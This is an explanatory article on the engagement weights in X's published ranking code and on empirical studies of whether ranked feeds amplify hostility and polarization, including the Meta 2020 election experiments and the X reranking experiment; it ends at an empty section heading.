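Twitter released its ranking code on 31 March 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay on the release, Narayanan called the formula the most important thing in it, because no major platform had published one before. These were its best-known weights:

| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Likes the post | 0.5 |
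| Retweets it | 1 |
| Replies | 13.5 |
| Replies, and the author responds | 75 |
| Watches at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Gives negative feedback | −74 |
| Reports the post | −369 |

Negative feedback included blocking or muting the author and asking to see less of them. PostEverywhere, which sells social media tools, attributes the figures to Twitter's documentation from April 2023.

Narayanan welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because people could improve their feeds by spending a little time telling Twitter what they didn't want. The formula also appeared to leave out any prediction of how long someone would pause on a post. Narayanan thought this was good too, because ranking by involuntary reactions spreads trashy posts that people stare at but would never share.

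Twitter's formula gave a reply the same weight whether it was a thank-you or an insult, so it rewarded arguments. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a guide to the 2023 code by ernests, calls the resulting conflict emergent rather than intentional. Facebook's 2018 formula also didn't distinguish friendly comments from hostile ones, although it weighted an ordinary comment 15 times as much as a like, compared with 27 times for a reply on Twitter.

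Many users concluded the opposite because they read the weights of a different ranker. Twitter's feed took some of its candidate posts from the company's search index, which had its own quick ranker. That ranker gave likes a weight of 30, retweets 20 and replies only 1. Users soon spread the claim that a like gave a post a "30× boost" and that replies hardly mattered. But the search ranker only helped choose which posts the main formula would score, and the main formula set their order. The mistake was easy to make because the code included the search ranker's weights but not the feed's.

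### Three releases in 2026

When X published its new code in January 2026, it left out the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). PiunikaWeb (2026) nevertheless presented the 2023 weights as findings from the new code. The newsletter roo told its readers that a reply the author answers is worth 150 likes, which is the 2023 weight for such a reply (75) divided by the weight for a like (0.5).

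Advice for creators also spread quickly. One user, in a thread with more than 350,000 views, advised people that X would reward those who "conversate", and others recommended video or sticking to a single topic. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that these users "can't possibly draw those conclusions from what was released".

In May, X added a small trained model that outsiders could run, but still no weights. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July to publish the whole codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matched it. The August release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger and included the weights. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) all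 examine the code and report the same values.

| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copies the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replies | 5 |
| Quotes the post | 5 |
| Sends it in a direct message | 5 |
| Follows the author | 4 |
| Shares it another way | 2 |
| Reposts it | 1 |
| Likes it | 0.5 |
| Clicks on the post | 0.4 |
| Opens a link to another site | 0.2 |
| Opens a photo or video | 0.05 |
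| Spends time on the post, per second | 0.004 |
| Visits the author's profile | 0 |
| Blocks the author | −31.2 |
| Taps "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mutes the author | −58.8 |
| Reports the post | −234 |

Replies now have 10 times the weight of likes, down from 27 times. The formula no longer has a separate term for a reply that the author answers. The closest replacement is a bonus that raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 when the viewer and the author follow each other. Quoting a post, which means reposting it with a comment, has five times the weight of a plain repost, whether the comment praises the post or mocks it.

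The negative weights don't follow the seriousness of the actions. Blocking someone is more drastic than muting them, yet its weight is only about half as large. Foreground Digital points to a comment in the code that helps explain this: each weight reflects both how much X values an action and how often people take it.

### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

The figure of 468 is 234 divided by 0.5. On the day of the release, Malk told readers in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that "One report can destroy your entire post". The claim spread so widely that X's engineers added a long explanation to the code on 14 August.

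As Antipov summarises it, the weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, not the number of people who have already acted. Suppose 500 people have liked a post and one has reported it. Neither number appears in the weighted sum for the next viewer. If the model predicts a 4% chance that this viewer will like the post and a 0.001% chance that they will report it, the like term adds 0.04 × 0.5, or 0.02 points, and the report term subtracts 0.00001 × 234, or about 0.0023. The report term therefore cancels about 12% of the like term.

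The weight on reports is large to make up for how rare they are. According to X, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. The average report term therefore subtracts less than half of what the average like term adds.

Actual reports can still affect what later viewers see, because the models are trained on them. X's engineers wrote that a reaction mainly changes what the system recommends to people who behave similarly, and that a negative reaction counts for ranking only if the person came across the post in their home feed. If members of a group chat share a link to a post and all report it, those reports should not affect its ranking as reports from the home feed would. JOPR cautions that a coordinated campaign could still affect moderation or other systems outside the formula. X's explanation therefore disproves the figure of 468 but does not show that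 mass reporting is harmless.

X's ranking code gives the estimated probability that someone will copy a post's link 40 times the weight of the estimated probability that they will like the post. People rarely copy links, so the first probability is usually tiny. It is the same mistake to conclude that a creator who persuades one follower to copy a link gains as much reach as 40 likes would bring.

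Even people who know the code well sometimes describe it as counting engagement. Foreground Digital explains that the system predicts engagement rather than counting it, then warns a few paragraphs later that one report or one mute outweighs many likes. ernests illustrates the 2023 formula with a post that gets 50 angry replies. In Engadget, the researcher Ruggero Lazzaroni describes the 2026 change as a move from counting real likes and shares to predicting them, although the 2023 formula already used predictions. People normally judge popularity by counts, and X displays them under every post.

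### A calm post and a provoking post

We can use the weights to calculate when a post that annoys people would outrank one that pleases them. Suppose post A is a photo of a restored railway station and post B says that people who cycle to work are selfish. The probabilities below are invented and all describe the same viewer.

| Action | Weight | Chance for A | Points | Chance for B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
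| Like | 0.5 | 2% | 0.0100 | 0.2% | 0.0010 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.2% | 0.0100 | 1.5% | 0.0750 |
| Report | −234 | 0.002% | −0.0047 | 0.02% | −0.0468 |
| Score | | | 0.0153 | | 0.0292 |

This viewer is a tenth as likely to like post B as post A and ten times as likely to report it, yet post B scores almost twice as much. It would still outscore post A if its author were a stranger, because X multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, which would leave post B with 0.0219. The formula has no term for anger, and post B scores higher because the viewer is likely to reply to it.

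Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance that the viewer will tap "not interested" on post B. This lowers its score by another 0.0432 points, to −0.014. According to JOPR, X squeezes negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, so post B falls from first place to below every post whose score was not negative.

If post A has no chance of getting a "not interested", the two posts tie when post B's chance is about one in 3,100. So the result depends on very small probabilities for one person and one post, which the model predicts least reliably.

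The formula also ranks provocative posts differently for different users. Someone who enjoys arguments is likely to reply and unlikely to tap "not interested", so post B will rank high for that person. Users who find such posts tiresome will see fewer of them once the model has learned this. With accurate predictions, provocative posts would go mostly to people likely to reply to them.

With the 2023 weights, post A would have scored 0.030 and post B 0.130, more than four times as much. A 0.1% chance of negative feedback would have reduced post B's score to 0.056, still well above post A's. On these assumptions, the 2026 weights are considerably less favourable to a post that starts arguments and irritates one viewer in a thousand. The change in weights doesn't show whether feeds became calmer, because X also replaced the model that makes the predictions.

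The example leaves out reading time. At 0.004 points per second, an extra three and a half seconds of predicted reading time on post A would close the gap. JOPR warns against taking this arithmetic too literally, because the model may rescale its time predictions. But if the predictions are in plain seconds, reading time could easily matter more than likes, even though it has the smallest positive weight in the table.

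Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) quotes the researcher Wiedemann, who goes further and argues that populist and right-wing actors draw a disproportionate share of reactions through emotional content and insults. In Wiedemann's view, Musk no longer has to ask programmers to build a political slant into the code, because the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. The example shows that the weights allow this, but researchers would need the model's real predictions or measurements of real feeds to show that it happens.

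### Changes since August

X has kept adjusting the formula. By early December 2026 it had raised the weight on likes from 0.5 to 0.708 and lowered the weight on clicks from 0.4 to 0.274. It changed "not interested" at least four times:

| When | "Not interested" |
|---|---|
| August | −43.2 |
| Late September | −47.52 |
| Mid-October | −52.27 |
| Early November | −53.07 |
| Early December | −55.72 |

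The weights on blocks, mutes and reports stayed the same. Only the ratios between weights affect the order that the sum produces, so doubling every weight would leave it unchanged. Relative to a like, "not interested" had a weight of 86 in August, 75 in November and 79 in December. This slight overall fall doesn't suggest that X has become steadily stricter about posts people don't want.

Both changes work against post B in the example. If replies still have a weight of 5, post B now ranks below post A once the chance of a "not interested" response exceeds about one in 5,500.

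On 20 October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk had announced two changes to make X's recommendations rely less on likes, reposts and replies. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that X was developing models to better predict how long people view a post and whether they finish reading it, and described the effect on users' feeds as uncertain.

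X has also written rules that it has not switched on. One would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post gets more than seven reposts per 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this "negativity" in the code. Unlike the weighted sum, the rule would use actual counts. It would penalize many posts that are not negative, such as a missing-person notice that people repost without liking.

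### Creators' rules of thumb

Creators can't see how the ranking model predicts users will respond to a post, so they share rules about what to post. Some of these rules describe a real part of the code, but often with the wrong numbers.

Many creators believe that replies count more than likes, and in August the formula did give a reply ten times the weight of a like. The advantage is smaller in practice because people reply less often than they like. For post A, the viewer was ten times less likely to reply than to like, so the two terms were equal. Replies add more than likes only when a post is unusually likely to get them. X has also added labels for posts that solicit replies, which may remove the points those replies would earn. Glitchwire, another guide for creators, valued a repost at about 20 likes, but in August a repost had only twice the weight of a like.

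The rule about links is harder to judge. Roo claimed that posts with links get "near-zero distribution", especially if the account doesn't pay for Premium. Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, still included "link penalties" in advice to musicians two weeks after X published its weights. The August formula has no penalty for links. It gives a small positive weight of 0.2 to opening one, so a 5% chance of someone opening a link adds as much to a post's score as a 2% chance of a like.

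Musk has given creators good reason to believe the rule. In October 2023 he wrote that the algorithm tried to optimize time spent on X, so links got less attention because people who click away spend less time there. In November 2024 he advised users to write a description in the main post and put the link in a reply, which he said would stop "lazy linking".

Musk's first explanation does not require a penalty on links. Someone who leaves to read an article often won't come back to like the post or reply to it, and the 0.2 for opening the link makes up for little of that. A model trained on this behaviour will predict fewer likes and replies for posts with links. Creators may therefore be right that their links do badly, even if nobody at X wrote a rule against them. The published weights do not show how large the effect is, and X could also have had an explicit penalty in 2023 or 2024 and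 since removed it. If X turned on the "negativity" rule, it would penalise some strangers' posts for attracting unusually many link clicks.

X's May list of 15 predicted actions did not include bookmarks, and in December their weight was zero, so a creator who asks followers to bookmark a post gains nothing from the bookmark term. Glitchwire, however, valued a bookmark at about ten likes.

X lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, but only among the posts competing for places in one viewer's feed at one moment. Some creators have a broader worry, that posting often will hurt their reach. The first post by an author keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44% and the fourth about 34%, and no post keeps less than 25%. If three posts by the same author would each have scored 0.030, X ranks them at 0.030, 0.019 and 0.013, so the second still ranks above a post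 by someone else that scored 0.015.

Foreground Digital concludes that the discount applies only to posts published minutes apart, so creators can avoid it by spacing them out. This probably works for followers who check X all day, since the system removes posts they have already seen. It works less well for followers who open the app once a day, because a morning post and an evening post can easily compete in the same feed. Antipov reports that posts stay eligible for up to 48 hours, although JOPR found that the limit varies between sources of candidate posts. The discount reduces the return from each additional post, but it does not lower the score of an author's first post. Separately, readers may tire of a prolific author and mute them.

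The last common rule is that a post succeeds or fails in its first minutes. According to Roo, the first 30 to 60 minutes decide 80% of a post's reach. PPC Land cited a threshold of 15 or 30 minutes. The weighted sum has no term for speed, and nothing in the published weights supports the 80% figure. Michael, the musician in Bucher's interviews, believed something similar about Facebook ten years earlier.

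Early reactions matter in a few places outside the weighted sum. In August, X's code included a boost for posts with fewer than 1,000 views by authors with fewer than 1,000 followers. It could lift one such post to about 15th or 16th place in a feed so that X could measure how people responded. X later extended the boost to authors with up to 50,000 followers. By December, a new post could compete for this place only during its first two hours or 200 views, and early likes helped decide which post got it. A post's first like and its 32nd like also each gave the system another way to find the post when choosing what to show strangers.

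So the early period is important for a small account, though for more specific reasons than the rule suggests. An account with millions of followers doesn't qualify for the boost. Its new posts may still benefit from early reactions if these change the model's predictions, but the published weights aren't enough to tell how much.

The case for posting videos may rest more on the term for time spent than on the weights for opening and watching a video. Opening a video has a weight of 0.05, a tenth of the weight on a like, and watching it has a further weight of 0.05, but only for videos of at least ten seconds. If the predicted watch time is 20 seconds and the time term uses plain seconds, that term alone adds 0.08 points.

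### What the published code leaves out

One critic quoted by Fortune (2023) called Twitter's 2023 code release "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo". Messing described it as highly redacted and incomplete but saw no sign that the published parts were inauthentic. Twitter also withheld most of the code for training its safety classifiers, which detect posts that break its rules, because it feared that people would use the code to evade detection.

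The August 2026 release addressed some of these complaints. Outsiders now have the weights, many of the visibility rules and X's code for training its ranking model, along with synthetic data to run that code on. They still do not have the trained model that ranks people's feeds, or the user behaviour records it was trained on. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous inventory of the release, also lists the prompts for X's content classifiers and the auction that selects adverts as missing. X also replaced several cutoffs in the safety rules with the placeholder 9.99.

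The missing data is the most serious of these gaps for anyone studying what the feed promotes. Narayanan notes that changing a model's training data generally affects its behaviour much more than changing the algorithm used to train it. A researcher who trained X's published code on invented users could get a feed that no real user would recognise. The weights show that a 1.5% chance of a reply adds 0.075 points, but not which posts get that estimate, which an outsider would need to know to find out whether insults do better than jokes.

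Researchers criticized X's January release as incomplete. Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms at the University of Graz, told Engadget that X had published the code to run the algorithm but not the model it requires. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted the training data, because biased data can make a model biased however it is designed. Thickstun's main worry was that such releases give a pretence of transparency, since nobody can use them for a real audit. He added that X was moving its decisions into neural networks that even its own engineers do not fully understand.

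These criticisms came six months before X published its weights, so the complaint about the weights no longer applies, but the objections about the model and the data still do. In its May description, X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" for judging which posts are relevant to a viewer, which leaves fewer human-written rules for readers of the code to find.

X says the release lets people check the system for themselves. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, it said it wanted users to be able to work out whether a platform is limiting their reach and whether the system is fair. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, suggested that users give the code and their own account data to a large language model and ask it what affects their posts. This might reveal a label or rule that applies to an account. But the language model cannot reproduce the scores without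 X's trained ranking model, so any explanation of why a particular post did badly would be partly a guess.

According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Coleman also told TechCrunch that outsiders can run some of the systems, including the ranker, and that X's engineers will consider changes the public submits. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that some scientists, whom X did not name, had seen the code before its release, and that Coleman promised X would listen to criticism.

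Many commenters on Slashdot doubted that the published code is what X actually runs. One expected the general codebase to be genuine, but not the "levers" that someone could pull on the live system. They offered no evidence of a mismatch, but X's record gives some grounds for suspicion. Social Media Today points out that Musk promised regular updates to the 2023 code, which X did not provide. Since August, X has published a new weight every few weeks, which is a better sign because it shows the company is at least maintaining the file. To settle the question, someone outside X would have to compare the file with the live system, as Musk said in July that reviewers would be able to do.

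## Do feeds ranked for engagement show people more hostility than they want?

X's published weights allow its feed to promote posts that start arguments, but whether it does depends on predictions that outsiders cannot see. Researchers therefore collect users' feeds and compare them with alternative feeds for the same people, usually chronological ones. This shows how much anger the ranking adds to what people would see anyway from the accounts they follow. To learn whether users want to see that added anger, researchers have to ask them.

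### Twitter's feed in February 2023

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American adults between 11 and 27 February 2023, a few weeks before Twitter published its ranking code. All of them used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension covered the page while it collected the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each person. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that the person followed.

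Each participant then answered questions about all of these tweets, roughly 20 in total, in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If a tweet was political, they also said how far left or right it leaned, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

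The study gives its results in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers varied in the chronological feed. On a bell curve, a rise of 0.24 standard deviations from the middle reaches about the 59th percentile, and a rise of 0.75 reaches about the 77th.

| Measure | Ranked feed relative to chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
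| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by readers, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Authors in the ranked feed also expressed more sadness and anxiety, but these differences were about half as large as the difference in anger. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, because companies keep the changes that bring users back. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety.

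The last two rows bear most directly on what people want. Overall, participants liked the ranked feed's tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones, but they liked its political tweets slightly less. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so more time spent did not mean that people preferred the political tweets they were shown.

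Readers can misjudge an author's mood, especially when they disagree with the author. The researchers therefore also asked GPT-4, a language model, the same questions about the tweets, and the results were similar.

The study's main weakness is that it captures one moment, and Twitter has since replaced both the weights and the model that makes the predictions. Participants were also younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43% in that survey. Rating 20 tweets one by one is unlike scrolling, where people skip most posts and may remember only one or two.

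### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want to. They then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranked feed, the new feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets.

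But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side were about as common as before, though the feed had fewer tweets from the other side. A Republican who said no to a tweet mocking Republicans and yes to one mocking Democrats would have got a less hostile feed overall, but with just as much hostility toward Democrats. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's.

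People wanted less hostility than Twitter showed them, but mainly less of the hostility aimed at them. Ranking by stated preference could leave them with a more one-sided view of politics than ranking by engagement does.

Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores, and the researchers avoided much of this problem by breaking the ties in favour of tweets without hostility. This greatly reduced the number of hostile tweets without showing people more tweets from their own side. The test had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts from the other side.

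Enjoyment and clicks can overstate how much someone values a feed. Economists often trust what people do over what they say, because people may give answers that make them look good. On this view, the time people spend on the ranked feed shows that they like it. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* tested this by comparing recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more, but they did not feel better off afterwards and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

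*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports a similar gap among Americans aged 18 to 24. Of the 38 people who met the other entry conditions, 34 said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The 20 people the researchers interviewed tended to blame the feed's ranking. This is weak evidence about hostility because the study measured the reliability of sources, and the researchers chose these 20 because they showed the gap.

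### Why an angry reply counts as interest

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared people's feeds with their values. The researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and achievement. A browser extension collected posts from their feeds, and a language model labelled the values those posts expressed.

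The comparison used only posts from accounts each person followed. The researchers checked which of these posts X's ranking was more likely to put in the For You feed, and which values those posts expressed. They then calculated how closely the order of those values matched the order of each person's own, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (the same).

Posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well (0.30), but the values that X's ranking amplified did not (−0.15). The ranking favoured posts about following rules, security and tradition, and disfavoured posts about caring and dependability. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A replication found a similar mismatch for Democrats, but a very small positive match for Republicans.

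A correlation of −0.15 is weak, and a post can go against someone's values without being hostile. For example, a friendly post about a village's harvest customs would count as a mismatch for a reader who cares little about tradition. The study is therefore better evidence that the feed departs from people's stated values than that it shows them a lot of hostility.

To explain the mismatch, the researchers looked at how people engaged with posts over the next 24 hours. The table shows how closely users' values matched the values in the posts they engaged with.

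| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

*Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The table does not support this for likes and reposts, which went mostly to posts that fitted people's values. Only Democrats' replies tended to go to posts that conflicted with their values.

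Replies made up 6.8% of the engagement, but Twitter's 2023 formula gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. Suppose Dana wants more cycle lanes and replies to a shopkeeper's post against them to say he is wrong. The formula treats this like any other reply. For the next similar post, the model might raise its estimate of the chance that she will reply from 0.5% to 2%. With a reply weight of 13.5, this adds 0.20 points to the post's score, as much as a rise of 40 percentage points in her chance of liking it.

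The model's prediction may be accurate, because Dana probably will reply again, but it is a mistake to treat her reply as a sign that she wants more such posts. Each new reply gives the model another example to learn from. Dana could tap "not interested", but she may not think to do so when she is eager to correct the shopkeeper. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, told Stanford HAI that people engage with some posts because they are angry, and that platforms misread this as a desire for more.

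Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, presents this loop as established, writing that X's algorithm "learns what you hate and shows you more of it". But Epstein told Gault that the study was observational. The researchers recorded what happened without changing anything, so several other explanations remain possible.

The researchers recorded people's replies after collecting the feeds, so these replies cannot have caused the amplification in those feeds. They may reflect older habits that did, but people mostly reply to what they see, so a feed full of opponents' posts could also produce replies to opponents. The analysis also rests on few replies. It had 961 engagement events with value labels, from 149 people, and if 6.8% of those events were replies, there were about 65.

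The ranking may also favour certain values for everyone. The study seems to have compared each person's values with a single set of amplification estimates calculated from all users. If X's ranking boosted posts about tradition for everyone, people who value tradition least would show a mismatch even if the model had learned nothing from their replies. Epstein and colleagues found that likes, reposts and replies across X matched Republicans' values better than Democrats', and Epstein told Gault that there may be more right-wing content on X.

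To separate these explanations, researchers could ask a random half of a group to stop replying to opponents for a month, then compare the two halves' feeds. Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test with more data.

Some of the same researchers also tried ranking feeds directly by users' values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let people set how much each value should count, then reordered posts from those people's X feeds accordingly. Across 188 feeds, the average correlation between the new order and X's was 0.06. If we ignore ties, this means the two orders put the same post first in about 53% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. X's order therefore contains very little information about people's values, but this doesn't show that its ranking works against them.

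### Facebook without the ranking

The largest experiment took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, and Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report it in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. Outside academics worked with Meta's researchers, who could change people's feeds directly. In August 2020 they invited adult users in the United States through messages at the top of their feeds, and around 40,000 volunteered, according to ABS-CBN's *Facebook's algorithm doesn't alter people's beliefs*. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group had a chronological feed and the rest kept the usual ranking.

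On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced people's exposure to uncivil content by almost half. This agrees with the Twitter study, even though Facebook uses a different ranking formula. But the chronological feed also contained about 15% more political content, and the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

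These results make more sense given that a chronological feed removes both Facebook's points for comments and reactions and its penalties on false and harmful posts. The experiment therefore compared the whole ranking system with none, and doesn't show what would happen if Facebook kept its penalties and stopped rewarding comments. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* notes that the leaked Facebook documents never treat a chronological feed as a reasonable alternative, partly because people follow far more Pages and groups than they could read in chronological order.

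After three months, people with the chronological feed were no less hostile to the other party than people with the ranked feed, and their views on political issues were no less polarized. The two groups also did not differ in political knowledge or turnout. Clegg cited this result, among other evidence, in Meta's defence. It is strong evidence against the idea that people can become less partisan within a few months by turning off the ranking.

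The experiment is weaker evidence about how ranking affects a whole country. Participants' friends still had ranked feeds and could pass on what they saw there. Three months may be too short to undo attitudes that people have held for years, and these were the months around a bitter presidential election. Participants with the chronological feed also spent less time on the platforms, so the experiment changed how much they saw as well as the order.

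A companion experiment kept the feed ranked but changed the sources people saw. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months. In the treatment group's feeds, Facebook moved down every post from friends, groups and Pages that shared the user's politics. Such sources then made up 36% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 54% for the control group. The treatment group saw less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. The study was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

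### The emergency measures during the experiment

Facebook changed its ranking while Guess and colleagues were comparing it with a chronological feed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, although they acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results.

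Bagchi and colleagues used separate data from Meta and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% from 3 November 2020 to early March 2021. The experiment's control group had this unusually strict version of the ranking for about seven of its 13 weeks. Readers could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation as well as the version in the study did.

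For every 100 views of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had about 59. If the emergency measures had lowered the ranked feed's number by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them. The ranked feed would still have had fewer of these views than the chronological feed, but 22% fewer instead of 41%.

This correction is rough. The measures covered only part of the period, which makes the correction too large, but false claims about the election may have surged at the same time and hidden some of the measures' effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news sites rated poorly for accuracy, while Guess and colleagues counted any post from a source with at least two reports.

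The criticism weakens the finding on incivility less. If the emergency measures also removed some uncivil posts from the ranked feed, the usual gap between the two feeds would be wider than the experiment found. The finding on polarization is harder to judge, because nobody knows how the control group would have felt about the other party under Facebook's everyday ranking.

Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin-Madison professor who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected their independence. According to Nyhan and colleagues, Meta could not block any of the results, and the lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis. But Bagchi and colleagues note that even if researchers register their plans in advance, the company can still change the system they are studying.

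### Changing the amount of hostility

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the hostile posts in people's X feeds, which none of the experiments discussed so far did. They worked without the company's help and reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Science published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They recruited Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, and 1,256 of them finished the ten-day study. A browser extension intercepted each person's For You feed and sent it to a language model, which scored the posts before the person saw them.

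The model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other side. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. After leaving feeds unchanged for three days, the researchers moved hostile posts far down one group's feeds, where people would see them only if they kept scrolling. For a second group, they added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds and matched to each person's own politics. Each group had its own control group with unchanged feeds. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news service that they had removed nothing, partly to avoid concerns about censorship.

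Moving hostile posts down reduced people's exposure to them by 91%, and adding more of them increased exposure by 23%. The day after the study, participants rated the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). People shown fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people shown more gave ratings 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Both estimates are uncertain, and the true warming effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4 degrees.

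People also rated their mood on a 100-point scale in short surveys shown in the feed. Anger fell by about 5 points in the first group and rose by about 5 in the second, and sadness changed in the same directions by about 4. The differences in reported emotions were gone by the final survey, so these effects seem to have been brief. Nobody measured whether the change in warmth outlasted the study.

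Piccardi and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the Facebook experiments, which found no change in polarization, but the interventions differed. Piccardi and colleagues moved the posts most likely to cause hostility so far down the feed that people saw very few of them, whereas Facebook's chronological feed halved uncivil content but showed more political content. They also surveyed people the next day and excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political. Their sample was two-thirds Democratic and used X on a computer in the months before an election. The results are good evidence that hostile posts affect people who see a lot of them, but the effect is probably smaller for people who see few.

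The experiment also gives some support to the view that ranking for engagement does not specifically favour hostility. Moving hostile posts down did not significantly change how often people opened X, how long they stayed, or how often they liked and reposted. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A formula trained on this behaviour might therefore promote political posts in general, including hostile ones.

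Milli and colleagues, however, found much more anger in the ranked feed even among political tweets alone. The way X chooses posts may explain part of the difference. Moderate and hostile posts both need high scores to reach the For You feed, so the ones that get there might draw similar engagement even if hostile posts usually draw more. The two studies also took place more than a year apart, and X keeps changing the feed.

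### How much of a feed is political?

Most posts in most people's feeds have nothing to do with politics.

| Feed | What the researchers counted | Share of posts seen or collected |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, US adults, June to September 2020 | Political content | 6.9% (median) |
| Facebook, US adults, June to September 2020 | News | 6.7% (median) |
| Facebook, US adults, September 2020 to February 2021 | Links to political news | 3.9% (overall) |
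| X, US users screened in summer 2024 | Politics and social issues | 12.1% (median), 17.1% (mean) |
| X, participants in the reranking experiment | Politics and social issues | 32% (mean) |

The first two rows come from Nyhan and colleagues and cover overlapping categories, so we cannot add them together. The third is from another study in the Meta project that Iyer describes. All three fit Facebook's own figure of 6% at the height of the 2020 campaign. The figures for X come from Piccardi and colleagues, who used a definition broad enough to include current events.

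For X, the first of the two rows represents ordinary users better, because the second covers only people who passed the 5% test, which more than a quarter of those screened failed. The mean is higher than the median because some people's feeds contain a lot of politics.

In the reranking experiment, a third of the political posts that participants saw before the intervention were hostile, or about 11% of all the posts they saw. If the same proportion held in the median screened feed, hostile political posts would make up about 4% of it. The share may be lower, since people with less political feeds may follow milder accounts.

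The folk account of a feed made up mainly of political rage is wrong for most people, even on X in an election year, though it is closer to the truth for the minority with very political feeds. These figures also leave out quarrels about football, celebrities or parenting. Milli and colleagues found more anger in Twitter's ranked feed across all tweets, so subjects other than politics may be affected too.

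### Do users and posters produce the hostility themselves?

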